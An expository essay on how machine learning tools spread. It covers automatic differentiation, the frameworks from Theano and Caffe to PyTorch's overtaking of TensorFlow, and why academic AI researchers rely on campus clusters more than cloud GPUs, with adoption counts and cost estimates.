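
Several people found reverse mode while working on unrelated problems. According to Griewank, Seppo Linnainmaa thought of it in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Linnainmaa didn't promote it as a fast way to compute gradients and published part of the work in English only in 1976. He heard little about it until Griewank telephoned in the late 1980s. Gerardi Ostrowski had used the method for models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa. In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first program that applied it automatically to code in an ordinary programming language. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself.

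Neural network researchers discovered reverse mode independently. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, Paul Werbos had a version by 1971 but could not publish it until around 1982, and Linnainmaa's paper had no influence on neural network research. David Rumelhart and colleagues made the method famous in 1986 under the name backpropagation.

From 1986, people who trained neural networks knew how to compute gradients efficiently by working backwards from the loss. But they had to derive the backward rule for each kind of layer by hand, program it, and write code to run the rules in the right order. AlexNet's GPU code was still written this way in 2012.

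Baydin and colleagues, who revised their survey for several years after 2015, attribute the delay mainly to machine learning and automatic differentiation being separate fields that knew little of each other and sometimes rediscovered each other's results. They also think misconceptions played a part, since people can easily mistake automatic differentiation for the nudging method, which is slow and inexact, or for symbolic differentiation, in which software manipulates whole formulas that can grow very long. Griewank wrote in 2012 that people still did not widely understand how little computation gradients take. In April 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that practitioners in machine learning and other fields "make scant use of available tools".

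Isolation can't be the whole explanation, because some leading neural network researchers had automatic differentiation very early. In 1988 Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun described SN, a neural network simulator that combined a general programming language with automatic differentiation. Neither SN nor its 2002 successor, Lush, spread widely. One likely reason is that most networks used the same few kinds of layer, so a laboratory could derive each layer's gradient rule once and reuse it for years.

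The tools from the other field were also a poor fit. Many served engineers who wrote simulations in Fortran or C. A tool that records every addition and multiplication can easily make a program ten times slower. Later frameworks reduced this slowdown by recording the multiplication of two large tables as one step, which suits neural networks because they spend most of their time on such multiplications.

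### The frameworks

| Framework | Available from | How users get gradients | What became easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch | 2002 (Torch7: 2011) | Ready-made rule for each layer | Assembling networks in a short script |
| Theano | 2008 in Montreal, 2010 for the wider field | Worked out from the user's formula | Trying a new design without calculus |
| Caffe | About December 2013 | Ready-made rule for each layer | Training and reusing image networks |
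| autograd | About 2015 | Worked out from an ordinary Python program | Using loops and branches freely |
| Keras | 2015 | Supplied by Theano, later also by TensorFlow | Describing a standard network in a few lines |
| TensorFlow | November 2015 | Worked out from the user's graph | Running one program on one machine or many |

Wikipedia's *Torch (machine learning)* dates the first report on Torch to October 2002. Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2011) presented Torch7 nine years later, in *Torch7*. It let researchers write in Lua, a simple scripting language, while fast CUDA routines did the arithmetic. Even then, flexible neural network libraries were "quite rare", according to a handbook chapter by Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2012).

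Theano was the first of these frameworks that did not require users to do any calculus by hand. Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal had used it since January 2008, and Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010) presented it in *Theano*, a paper at a conference on scientific Python. A user wrote the loss as a formula in Python, which Theano stored as a graph of operations, and requested the gradient with one more line of code. Theano then went backwards through the graph, built a formula for each derivative and translated everything into C++ or CUDA.

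Baydin and colleagues do not count Theano's method as automatic differentiation in the strict sense, because Theano wrote out formulas for the derivatives before running anything. The difference hardly mattered to a researcher who wanted to avoid calculus, but it did matter for networks with loops. If the length of a loop depended on the data, a Theano user could not write it as an ordinary Python loop and had to use a special operation called Scan. The Harvard package autograd differentiated ordinary Python programs as they ran, a design that PyTorch later made popular.

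Caffe, written mainly by Yangqing Jia when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, provided layers, such as convolutions, with forward and backward passes already programmed. The user listed the layers in a text file, and Caffe ran the backward passes in the right order. Researchers could combine existing layers without doing any calculus, but Caffe did not differentiate formulas, so anyone who invented a new kind of layer still had to derive and program its backward pass.

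This was enough for many people in computer vision. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that replicating a published network could take months, and they supplied trained copies of AlexNet and other networks that users could adapt to new tasks. They reported in June 2014 that many research projects at Berkeley and other universities had used Caffe in the six months since its release.

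The date when most researchers had adopted automatic differentiation depends on whether Caffe users count. They no longer derived gradients because other people had already done it for them, whereas Theano derived gradients automatically. Counting only users of Theano and similar tools gives a later date than counting everyone who no longer derived gradients.

### How frameworks hid CUDA

Each framework that spared researchers from working out gradients by hand also spared them most of the GPU programming. Theano and Caffe users could move a program from the CPU to the GPU by changing one setting. By 2010, about 90% of Theano's operations on single-precision numbers, the kind that GPUs handled best, had a GPU version.

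Theano's GPU code was slower than expert CUDA code, but it took almost no effort to write. Bergstra and colleagues trained a small network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units about 5.8 times faster on a GTX 285 than on a CPU, and a convolutional network 4.9 times faster. Scherer and Behnke had reported speedups of around 100 times with hand-written code on the same model of card. Some of that gap comes from differences in the networks and in the CPU programs used as baselines, but a careful CUDA programmer could probably still write faster code than Theano did.

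The adoption of GPUs therefore encouraged the adoption of automatic differentiation, and vice versa. Researchers content to write gradients by hand in MATLAB could now get a GPU's speed by moving to a framework, and those who wanted a GPU no longer had to learn CUDA. Researchers could also try unusual network designs at full speed without writing new GPU code for each one.

Frameworks can't explain much of the rapid change at the ImageNet contest, because Caffe came out only at the end of 2013, after most entrants had changed their method. Theano, Torch and Krizhevsky's own code were available, though Jia and colleagues listed Krizhevsky's code as discontinued by mid-2014. Frameworks probably did more to bring GPUs to the much larger group of researchers who took up neural networks after the contest had shown what these networks could do.

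### What anyone counted

No good series shows how many researchers worked out gradients by hand before 2015. Researchers rarely mentioned in their papers that they had done so, and those who wrote their own code had no framework to name, so even a search of every paper from 2010 would not give the number. The evidence from that time consists of remarks by specialists, such as the two quoted above from 2012 and 2014. Both came from people promoting a competing tool or method, who had some reason to stress how little others were using.

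The best early count of framework mentions is in *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data* (Mahmud, Kaiser and Hussain, 2020), which reports a scan of about 2,000 machine learning papers posted to the preprint archive arXiv in March 2017. TensorFlow was mentioned most, followed by PyTorch, Caffe, Keras, Torch and Theano.

PyTorch's second place is hard to believe, because PyTorch had been public for only two months at the time of the scan. Mahmud and colleagues say the percentages are weighted but don't explain how. If they divided each tool's share by its age, that would raise PyTorch's ranking and lower that of Theano, the oldest Python framework on the list. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how many papers used each tool, but it does show that by early 2017 authors were naming at least six frameworks that computed gradients.

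Bookmarks on GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code, give larger numbers but are weaker evidence of adoption by researchers, because anyone can bookmark a project, including students and software developers who never write a paper. *Charting Stacks*, published by the analyst firm RedMonk in June 2016, used bookmark counts to show more interest in TensorFlow from its first day than any rival had ever had. By October 2017, according to Mahmud and colleagues, TensorFlow had 74,463 bookmarks, Caffe and Keras about 20,800 each and Theano 7,171.

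Such totals also keep rising after people begin to leave. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (*Theano*, 2016) counted 1,280 copies of Theano's code on GitHub in May 2016, and Mahmud and colleagues counted 2,319 in October 2017. Yet Theano's development ended that year, as *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023) notes. Al-Rfou and colleagues also reported 38,000 downloads of Theano in a month and more than 3,000 members of its user forum. These figures suggest a sizeable group of users but don't show what share of the field they made up.

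### The lags

The table takes 2016 as the year when most people who trained neural networks no longer derived gradients by hand. This date is a judgement, and each lag could be about two years shorter or one year longer. Most of these people were unlikely to be using automatic differentiation before 2014, given the remark about "scant use" in April of that year. By October 2016, *A Tour of TensorFlow* (2016) presented software libraries as the ordinary way to turn a network's mathematics into a program.

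| Start date | Year | Lag to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa describes reverse mode | 1970 | 46 years |
| Speelpenning's automatic program | 1980 | 36 years |
| Backpropagation becomes widely known | 1986 | 30 years |
| SN, with automatic differentiation for neural networks | 1988 | 28 years |
| Theano in use in Montreal | 2008 | 8 years |
| Theano presented to other researchers | 2010 | 6 years |
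| Caffe released | Late 2013 | 2 to 3 years |

The year 2010 is the fairest starting date for a comparison with CUDA, because by then people outside Montreal could use a tool that didn't require them to do calculus or program GPUs. Counting from 1970 would mostly measure how long an idea took to spread between fields, and counting from 1988 would measure how long neural networks remained a minority interest. The Caffe date suits only researchers who wanted to train standard image networks.

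Automatic differentiation has no clear time to demonstration. It gives the same gradient as correct hand-written code, so a network trained with it scores no better on a benchmark, and no contest could have shown its value the way ImageNet did for GPUs. It saved hours of work and prevented mistakes, but researchers noticed these benefits only after trying a framework or watching a colleague use one.

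The six-year figure is also a poor measure of how long experienced researchers took to switch, because many users in 2016 were newcomers who had learned on Theano, Caffe or TensorFlow and had never derived gradients by hand.

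## How fast did researchers move from TensorFlow to PyTorch?

PyTorch took about two years to overtake TensorFlow in papers at the leading machine learning conferences. Facebook released it in January 2017, when most people who trained neural networks already had a framework that computed gradients and ran on GPUs. By mid-2019, PyTorch had the majority of papers that named one of the two frameworks at every major conference held that year. Companies moved later, and users of the data science website Kaggle moved only in late 2023.

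### Static graphs and eager execution

The original TensorFlow, like Theano before it, worked in two stages. The user's program first described the whole calculation as a static graph, a plan of the operations to perform. A component called a session then ran the graph on real data. PyTorch instead runs each line as soon as Python reaches it, which is called eager execution, and records the operations for the backward pass.

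The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Take the small network from the last section, with x = 2, w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5, and suppose a researcher wants to check the result of the first multiplication, which should be 3. In the original TensorFlow the code would look roughly like this:

```
x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32)
a = 1.5 * x
p = 0.5 * a * a
print(a)                            # a description of the step, no number

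with tf.Session() as sess:
    print(sess.run(a, {x: 2.0}))    # 3.0
```

The first print is useless because nothing has been calculated yet. To see the 3, the researcher has to open a session, ask for `a` and supply a value for x. In a network with dozens of layers, someone looking for the step that first produced a faulty number had to choose which results to fetch, run the graph, and then often choose again. The same check in PyTorch needs no session:

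```
x = torch.tensor(2.0)
a = 1.5 * x
print(a)                            # 3.0
p = 0.5 * a * a
```

The researcher can also pause the program at any line with Python's ordinary debugger and inspect everything computed so far. In a 2019 study for The Gradient, Horace He lists this among the main reasons researchers liked PyTorch, along with an interface that resembles NumPy, the standard Python library for tables of numbers.

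PyTorch also made loops easier to write. A network that reads a sentence one word at a time needs more steps for a longer sentence, and PyTorch users could write this without anything like Theano's Scan. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) argue in *PyTorch*, the developers' paper on its design, that neural networks had grown from simple sequences of layers into varied programs full of loops and recursive functions, and that ordinary Python suited such programs better.

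A static graph gives software the whole calculation in advance, so the software can rearrange it to run faster or save it to run without Python, for example on a phone. These advantages mattered more to companies than to researchers.

### Why eager execution did not slow researchers down

Python is a slow language, but PyTorch can run a network line by line from Python without wasting much GPU time, because Python queues operations for the GPU without waiting for the results. When Paszke and colleagues traced the training of ResNet-50, a standard image network, the GPU took about three times as long to run the operations as the CPU took to queue them.

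PyTorch's developers then timed six networks in PyTorch and up to five other frameworks on a single GPU, and PyTorch was within 17% of the fastest on each. It trained ResNet-50 at 212 images a second, compared with 200 for TensorFlow, and a translation network at 15,512 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 9,631. Although the developers were testing their own software, the near-tie on most image networks is believable because the frameworks used the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic.

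Eager execution was available before 2017 in Chainer, a framework released in mid-2015. Deep Learning with Python's *Introduction to ML frameworks* names Chainer as one of the sources of PyTorch's ideas. Paszke and colleagues say that eager execution made Chainer slower. In their tests it trained AlexNet at about half PyTorch's rate, but it was the fastest framework on ResNet-50, so speed can't be the whole reason it remained a niche tool. Facebook's resources probably helped PyTorch. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, also credits the team's deliberate choice to concentrate on researchers in the first year and support them carefully (*Decisions and Pivots*, 2022). Eager execution took about three and a half years to win over most researchers, counted from Chainer's release instead of PyTorch's.

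### TensorFlow's changing interface

TensorFlow's developers also made it harder to stay with it. According to The Gradient, they promoted layers, slim, estimators and tf.keras one after another as interfaces for building networks. Each change left users with tutorials and published code written in an older style.

Near the end of 2018 the TensorFlow team announced that version 2.0 would use eager execution by default, and they released it in September 2019. This removed PyTorch's most obvious advantage, but users who wanted the speed and portability of a graph now had to convert their eager code into one. One way is to run a function once and record its operations, but the recording misses any branch that the run did not take. PyTorch's own graph tool, TorchScript, had the same difficulty, but it was an optional addition and existing PyTorch programs worked as before. Horace He also gathered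 from issue trackers and online forums that TensorFlow's eager mode had serious problems with speed and memory.

TensorFlow 2.0 came too late to cause the shift to PyTorch in research, though it may have pushed some companies to reconsider. PyTorch already had a majority at the conferences of spring and summer 2019, whose papers had been written months before. El Aoun, Tidjon and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks*, blame version 2.0 for TensorFlow's decline. They found that calls to TensorFlow in popular open-source projects fell from 2019 while calls to PyTorch rose, and they read this as a sign that developers struggled to adapt. Their only evidence for this explanation is the coincidence in time.

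### Counting conference papers

Horace He searched papers from the main conferences in computer vision, language processing and general machine learning for the names TensorFlow and PyTorch. His counts leave out papers that mention both, and papers with an author from Google or Facebook, where the employer's own framework was the natural choice. The first four columns below come from his figures for 2018 and 2019, and the last is calculated from them.

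| Conference | PyTorch papers | TensorFlow papers | PyTorch's share of the two | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (vision) | 82 → 280 | 116 → 125 | 41% → 69% | 3.8 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 → 66 | 34 → 21 | 26% → 76% | 2.0 |
| ACL (language) | 26 → 103 | 34 → 33 | 43% → 76% | 3.1 |
| ICLR (general) | 24 → 70 | 54 → 53 | 31% → 57% | 4.0 |
| ICML (general) | 23 → 69 | 40 → 53 | 37% → 57% | 5.4 |
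| All five | 167 → 588 | 278 → 285 | 38% → 67% | 3.6 |

PyTorch's lead in 2019 was largest at the two language conferences. Language researchers often worked with networks whose shape changed from sentence to sentence, which may be why eager execution was more useful to them.

The exclusions probably make PyTorch's share look slightly too high. Leaving out Google removes a large group of TensorFlow users, and Google researchers are part of the field even if they had less choice. The search also misses papers that name only Keras, which in those years usually ran on TensorFlow. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, more than half of TensorFlow's users were using it through Keras by mid-2016. Horace He tested the effect of both choices in an appendix and still concluded that PyTorch had become dominant in research. Papers that name no framework are a larger source of uncertainty. Hogarth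 and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field by two technology investors, found that only 20 to 35% of conference papers named the framework they used.

### How steep was the curve?

The last column of the table applies the logistic formula from the first section, with the ceiling set at 100% of papers naming one of the two frameworks. With that ceiling, the formula implies that the logarithm of the ratio of PyTorch papers to TensorFlow papers rises in a straight line. At CVPR it rose from ln(82/116) = −0.35 to ln(280/125) = 0.81 in one year, a slope of about 1.15 per year. At that rate, PyTorch's share would take 4.4/1.15 = 3.8 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

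These figures only illustrate the method, because each conference has just two data points. A line through two points always fits exactly, so the figures can't test whether the real curve was logistic. The counts are also small. For ICML, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 23 years if the papers are treated as a random sample. The difference between ICML and ACL could easily be chance, although NAACL does look faster than ICML.

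The estimated length of the climb also depends on the assumed ceiling. If PyTorch were going to level off at 80% at ICML, the same two counts would imply a climb of 4.2 years instead of 5.4. When the lines are extended backwards, the one for CVPR reaches 10% in late 2016 and the one for ICML in mid-2016, both before PyTorch was public, so use at these conferences must have risen faster at first than it did between 2018 and 2019.

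The date when PyTorch passed 50% is more reliable because it falls between the two counts. Depending on the conference, the lines cross 50% between September 2018 and March 2019, 20 to 26 months after PyTorch's release. Researchers had chosen their tools some months earlier.

Broader counts point to a slightly later date. Paszke and colleagues counted monthly arXiv mentions of eight frameworks, including Caffe, Keras and Theano, from January 2017 and plotted PyTorch's share of the total. This gives PyTorch a lower share than Horace He's method would, because a paper that used Keras on top of TensorFlow and named both added two mentions, while a PyTorch paper usually added one. The plot's caption instead describes the percentage of framework-naming papers that mention PyTorch, which would be higher.

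Lorica (2019) published the totals from a similar search by researchers at RISELab, a Berkeley computing lab. From January to June 2019, about 1,800 arXiv papers mentioned TensorFlow and about as many mentioned PyTorch. Mentions of PyTorch had grown by 194% in a year and mentions of TensorFlow by 23%, according to Gradient Flow's *One simple chart*. This implies that about 610 papers mentioned PyTorch and 1,460 mentioned TensorFlow in the first half of 2018. PyTorch's share of the two therefore rose from about 30% to 50% in a year, a slope that implies five years to go from 10% to 90%. arXiv includes papers by Google researchers and by many people outside machine learning who apply neural networks to their own subjects, and both groups probably switched more slowly than conference authors.

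### Switchers and newcomers

At ACL, TensorFlow papers fell from 34 to 33 while PyTorch papers rose from 26 to 103. Across all five conferences, PyTorch papers increased by 421 and TensorFlow papers by seven.

Totals like these could reflect growth in the field as well as switching, but Hogarth and Benaich followed individual authors. Of 161 people who had published more TensorFlow papers than PyTorch papers in 2018, 55% switched to PyTorch within about two years. The opposite happened in 15% of cases.

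The two sources together give a rough estimate of how much the switchers contributed. Suppose that people who moved to PyTorch wrote 55% of the 278 TensorFlow papers in 2018, that people who moved to TensorFlow wrote 15% of the 167 PyTorch papers, and that everyone kept publishing at the same rate. The net gain for PyTorch is then about 153 − 25 = 128 papers, or 30% of the 421. The true contribution by 2019 may have been smaller, because Hogarth and Benaich published in October 2020 and some of their authors probably switched only that year. The other 70% came from people new to these conferences, users of older frameworks such as Theano and Torch, and authors who published more papers or had not named their framework before.

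Even the 55% may overstate how many people learned a new tool. Professors often co-author papers they supervise without writing any of the code, and they count as switchers when a new doctoral student prefers PyTorch. In a field that trains many students, the dominant tool can change in two years while many people who write code keep the one they learned first.

### Why the majority kept growing

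Horace He predicted in 2019 that researchers would be slow to return to TensorFlow, if they returned at all, even if version 2.0 matched PyTorch's features. Once most researchers use one framework, newcomers find more published code in it that they can build on directly. Authors who want others to use their work have a reason to release it in the same framework, which adds to that code. Collaborators are also likely to know it already. Google's researchers and those outside the company would find it harder to build on each other's work.

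The prediction was correct, but the argument for it doesn't explain how PyTorch overtook TensorFlow, which had all of these advantages in 2017. Two things probably made it easier for researchers to switch. Research projects often last only a few months, so researchers could change framework between projects without rewriting anything. Both frameworks also used Python and called the same Nvidia libraries, so most of what TensorFlow users knew still applied. Once PyTorch was ahead, shared code and collaborators helped it keep and extend its lead.

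### Companies, Kaggle users and older projects

Organisations that could start afresh moved to PyTorch early. The online course provider fast.ai switched its teaching to PyTorch in 2017, when TensorFlow still had far more users. OpenAI (2020) announced on 30 January 2020 that it would standardise on PyTorch. Its teams had previously chosen a framework for each project, and OpenAI said that many had already switched. It also said that the switch had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days, but it published no measurements.

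In 2019, most companies still lagged behind researchers in moving to PyTorch. In Lorica's survey of more than 1,300 people about AI in business, about half used TensorFlow and a third used PyTorch. *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group, notes that 10.3% of software developers in the 2019 Stack Overflow survey reported using TensorFlow and 3.3% PyTorch or its predecessor Torch. It also counts 166 PyTorch papers and 74 TensorFlow papers at NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference, in December 2019. However, Horace He's figures for new job advertisements in 2018 and 2019 were close, with 1,541 for TensorFlow and 1,437 for PyTorch, so employers' demand for the two had become nearly equal even though TensorFlow was still more widely used.

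Companies had good reasons to wait. A 10% speedup makes no difference to most researchers, but it can save a large company millions. Companies also needed to run finished models on phones or on servers without Python, and to replace a model without taking a service offline. TensorFlow's developers had built it for these jobs. PyTorch got support for phones in October 2019, on the day The Gradient published its study, and that support was still experimental. Much of the delay in industry was a lag in availability, in the terms Griliches used for hybrid corn, so measuring it from January 2017 makes companies look slower than they were.

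Existing code also slowed companies down. Facebook's products ran on an older framework, Caffe2. In June 2021, more than four years after releasing PyTorch, Facebook reported that it was over a year into moving all its AI systems to it (Facebook, 2021). By then it had more than 1,700 PyTorch models in production, and 93% of its new training models for identifying and analysing content used PyTorch. Checking that a converted model matched the old one could take engineers a few weeks, which is a lot of work for a company with thousands of models. Researchers starting a new project don't have to do this work.

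The same effect appears in the 1,484 open-source Python projects that El Aoun and colleagues studied. They chose the projects in 2021, requiring each to be active and to have more than 50 GitHub stars and more than three contributors. Overall, the projects contained almost twice as many calls to TensorFlow functions as to PyTorch functions, even though the yearly number of TensorFlow calls had been falling since 2019. Established projects like these tend to keep the framework they started with.

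Among the groups with a clear date for when PyTorch overtook TensorFlow, Kaggle's users were the slowest. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, extracted the libraries loaded by about 5.4 million public notebooks, or shared programs, and found that PyTorch took the lead only in late 2023. The notebooks are a poor sample of researchers, though, because many come from students taking courses, people often copy older notebooks, and Google has owned Kaggle since 2017.

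| Group | What the count measures | When PyTorch overtook TensorFlow | Time from PyTorch's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five research conferences | Papers naming one of the two | September 2018 to March 2019 | 20 to 26 months |
| arXiv | Papers naming each | About the first half of 2019 | Just over 2 years |
| People using AI in business | Survey answers | Not by 2019 | More than 2 years |
| Kaggle | Notebooks loading each | Late 2023 | Almost 7 years |

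The conferences and Kaggle adopted the same free software about five years apart, a larger gap than between any two of the conferences.

### PyTorch's share since 2019

By October 2020, Hogarth and Benaich had found that 75% of the conference papers that named their framework used PyTorch and not TensorFlow. Among public programs accompanying papers, they found that 47% used PyTorch, 18% used TensorFlow, and the rest used something else. The first figure is higher mainly because it covers only papers that name a framework.

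More recent figures are harder to trust. The PyTorch project's own review of its year (PyTorch, 2024) puts PyTorch at over 70% of "AI research implementations". The figure comes from the annual report of the Linux Foundation, the parent of the foundation that runs PyTorch, so both organisations have an interest in a high number. It is at least a plausible continuation of the 47% in 2020, if the two count similar things, but no independent count of papers seems to go much beyond 2020. JAX, a newer framework from Google, had only 4.2% of the framework-based code released with papers in 2024, according to Papers with Code figures reported in *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

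Cai and colleagues also give evidence that old code may hold people back less in future. While they were developing their test, the AI model GPT-5.5 translated 12 PyTorch projects into JAX on the same kind of hardware and passed 116 of 117 checks, including matching gradients. Translation was harder when the project also had to move to Google's TPU chips. The best of seven coding agents succeeded with 15 of 20 projects, and the average success rate was 31%. The conversion and checking that took Facebook's engineers weeks in 2021 would probably take much less time today, at least where the hardware stays the same.

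## Why did cloud computing spread less among academic researchers?

Amazon has rented out servers by the hour since 2006 and servers with GPUs since 2010. Academic AI researchers still rely mainly on computers their institutions own, and 85% of those in a small 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing. One reason is that owning machines is much cheaper than renting them if a university keeps them busy. Another is that researchers usually pay little or nothing to use campus machines, while cloud bills tend to come out of their grants.

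### Renting a GPU

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a test version of its cloud server rental service in August 2006. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, customers paid 10 cents an hour for a virtual machine about as fast as a 1.7 GHz processor and could rent as many as they needed.

AWS launched its first GPU servers on 15 November 2010 and advertised them as needing "no upfront investment or long-term commitment" (AWS, 2010). Each server had two Nvidia Tesla M2050 chips with 3 gigabytes of memory each and cost $2.10 an hour, according to AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*. Customers still needed software that could use CUDA.

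Almost two years before AlexNet, anyone with a credit card could rent two GPUs from Amazon with as much memory as Krizhevsky's. Training AlexNet took five to six days, which would have cost $250 to $300 on the rented chips if they had been as fast as his gaming cards. His two cards cost about $1,000 together, so buying them was cheaper than renting after about four runs, and most projects need far more runs than that.

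Amazon was also slow to update the hardware it rented out. In late September 2016 it added servers with up to eight Nvidia K80 cards, its first new servers for GPU computing since 2010, according to TOP500 (2016), a site that ranks supercomputers. By then the M2050 was several generations old.

Google offered a free alternative, Colaboratory (Colab), which lets people write and run Python in a web browser on Google's computers. Nextgov's *Nerds Rejoice* (2017) reported that Google opened it to the public in October 2017. Colab had no GPUs at first. By February 2018, users could train networks on a K80 GPU for free, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Development with Google Colab, TensorFlow, Keras & PyTorch* (2018). Sessions could last at most 12 hours, which was enough for coursework and small experiments but awkward for training runs of several days.

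### What changes for the researcher

A researcher who rents cloud GPUs doesn't have to raise the money for a server or wait for a turn on the campus cluster, the machines a university shares among its staff and students. One academic in the 2024 survey reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. Renting also lets a group use 64 GPUs for a week and none the week after.

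Cloud users pay for every hour they rent a server, including hours wasted by a faulty program. If an eight-GPU server costs $30 an hour and a student forgets to switch it off from Friday evening to Monday morning, those 60 hours cost $1,800. On a campus cluster, the same mistake would annoy other users, but the student's supervisor wouldn't get a bill.

Cloud customers sometimes have to wait for GPUs too. AWS has since 2023 let customers reserve GPUs for a future date, according to its *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*. Customers would have little reason to book ahead if they could always get the chips they wanted immediately.

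### Who uses the cloud

The larger of the two main surveys came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. CSET added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. In spring and summer 2022 it received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the people who completed the survey, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

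| | Used on-premises compute | Used only on-premises compute |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 82% | 46% |
| Industry | 52% | 22% |

The other survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries. The team, based at Brown University, recruited them over three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. About 60% were doctoral students. Asked for their monthly cloud computing budget, 85% said they had none.

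People can use the cloud without a budget for it, through Colab, free credits from a cloud company, or a collaborator's account. This may help explain why 54% of CSET's academics used something other than on-premises compute for at least part of their work, while only 15% of the Brown sample had a cloud budget. Some of CSET's 54% may also have meant a national supercomputer. The samples differ too. CSET wrote to published authors, including professors who control grants, and many doctoral students wouldn't know what their laboratory could spend.

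For a random sample of 50 people, a result of 85% has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 92%. The greater worry is that the 50 were volunteers. Academics who are short of computing power had more reason to answer a survey about it, and they may also be less likely to have a cloud budget. If academics without a budget were three times as likely to reply as those with one, the survey would find 85% without a budget when the true share was 65%. The bias would have to be much stronger than that for most academics to have had a cloud budget, so the claim that most had none is fairly safe, though the exact share is uncertain.

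CSET's sample is larger but also selective. If CSET invited everyone on its list, fewer than 2% replied.

### Owning and renting an eight-GPU machine

Khandelwal and colleagues attribute their result mainly to cost. They put the price of a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from AWS for five years.

The parts they list for the owned machine, eight GPUs at $19,000 each and a server at about $10,500, come to about $163,000. That leaves out electricity, cooling and staff. If the machine draws 6 kilowatts around the clock and power costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $32,000 over five years. A fifth of a technician's time, at $100,000 a year for a full-time technician, adds another $100,000 over the same period. The total is then about $295,000, still less than half the cost of renting.

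All of this assumes that someone uses the machine day and night. A five-year reservation costs the same however much the machine is used, so a group with less work would rent by the hour instead. The reserved price is about $15 an hour over the 43,800 hours in five years. Cloud companies charge more without a long commitment, so the table also shows a hypothetical price of $30 an hour. The table uses the $200,000 figure for the cost of owning.

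| Share of the time in use | Hours over five years | Cost of owning | Renting at $15 an hour | Renting at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,190 | $200,000 | $33,000 | $66,000 |
| 10% | 4,380 | $200,000 | $66,000 | $131,000 |
| 25% | 10,950 | $200,000 | $164,000 | $329,000 |
| 50% | 21,900 | $200,000 | $329,000 | $657,000 |
| 100% | 43,800 | $200,000 | $657,000 | $1,314,000 |

If renting a machine costs $30 an hour, owning one is cheaper when it is used more than about 15% of the time, or about 3.6 hours a day. At $15 an hour, the threshold is about 30%.

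Many individual laboratories fall below both thresholds. Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight A100s could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, in nine days. A laboratory that trains one such model a year would need an eight-A100 machine for 1,080 hours over five years. Renting the machine at $30 an hour would cost about $32,000, and buying one would cost six times as much.

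But universities can share machines between laboratories. Forty laboratories with the same needs would keep one machine busy nearly all the time, and each one's share of the price would be $5,000. They would have to wait for one another, though, and the queues that academics complain about are partly a result of the heavy use that makes owning cheap. In the Brown survey, 66% of academics rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a scale of 5, and 41% said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines.

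People who run campus clusters reached the same conclusion about cost. Chalker, Hillegas and colleagues, in *Cloud and on-premises data center usage, expenditures*, surveyed 53 institutions, nearly all in the US, between November 2019 and January 2020. On-premises machines were the main source of computing at 83% of them. Twenty-three had assessed the cloud for heavy computing and found it too expensive. None thought it better value for most of its work, though three thought it suited some of their work better. The respondents' jobs often depend on campus machines, so they had a reason to favour them, but the arithmetic above also suggests that any cluster in steady use is cheaper than the cloud.

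### Who gets the bill

Many universities pay for their clusters centrally. In the survey by Chalker and colleagues, 45 of the 53 institutions had a regular budget that covered running costs or staff without charging researchers. Money for cloud computing mostly comes from elsewhere. Harvard University published a survey of institutions in which outside grants ranked first as a source of funds for research in the cloud, followed by credits from cloud companies. Departmental and central funds came last.

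Researchers can therefore face a very different price from the one their university pays. If the university's own machine stood idle most of the time, renting would be cheaper for the university as a whole. But the laboratory that needs 1,080 hours over five years would still prefer the university's machine, because using it is free and renting would take $32,000 from the laboratory's grant, which could otherwise help to pay a student. Among all the researchers CSET surveyed, about half said they would spend a doubled project budget on people first, and about a fifth said they would spend it on computing first.

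Grant rules can make the difference larger. Universities charge overheads as a percentage of much of a grant's spending, and on US federal grants this charge generally applies to services but not to expensive equipment. At a rate of 50%, $100,000 of cloud computing would use up $150,000 of a grant, while a $100,000 server would use up $100,000. It isn't clear how often this happens. In the Harvard survey, nearly all institutions had the same overhead policy for cloud and on-premises spending, though some respondents may have been thinking of fees for the campus cluster rather than buying machines.

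Cloud companies offset some of the cost with academic discounts and free credits, but someone has to apply for them. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, reports that specialists at Rice University help academics apply for credits and put them in touch with cloud companies case by case. Credits also run out, so it is risky to rely on them for a doctoral project that lasts several years.

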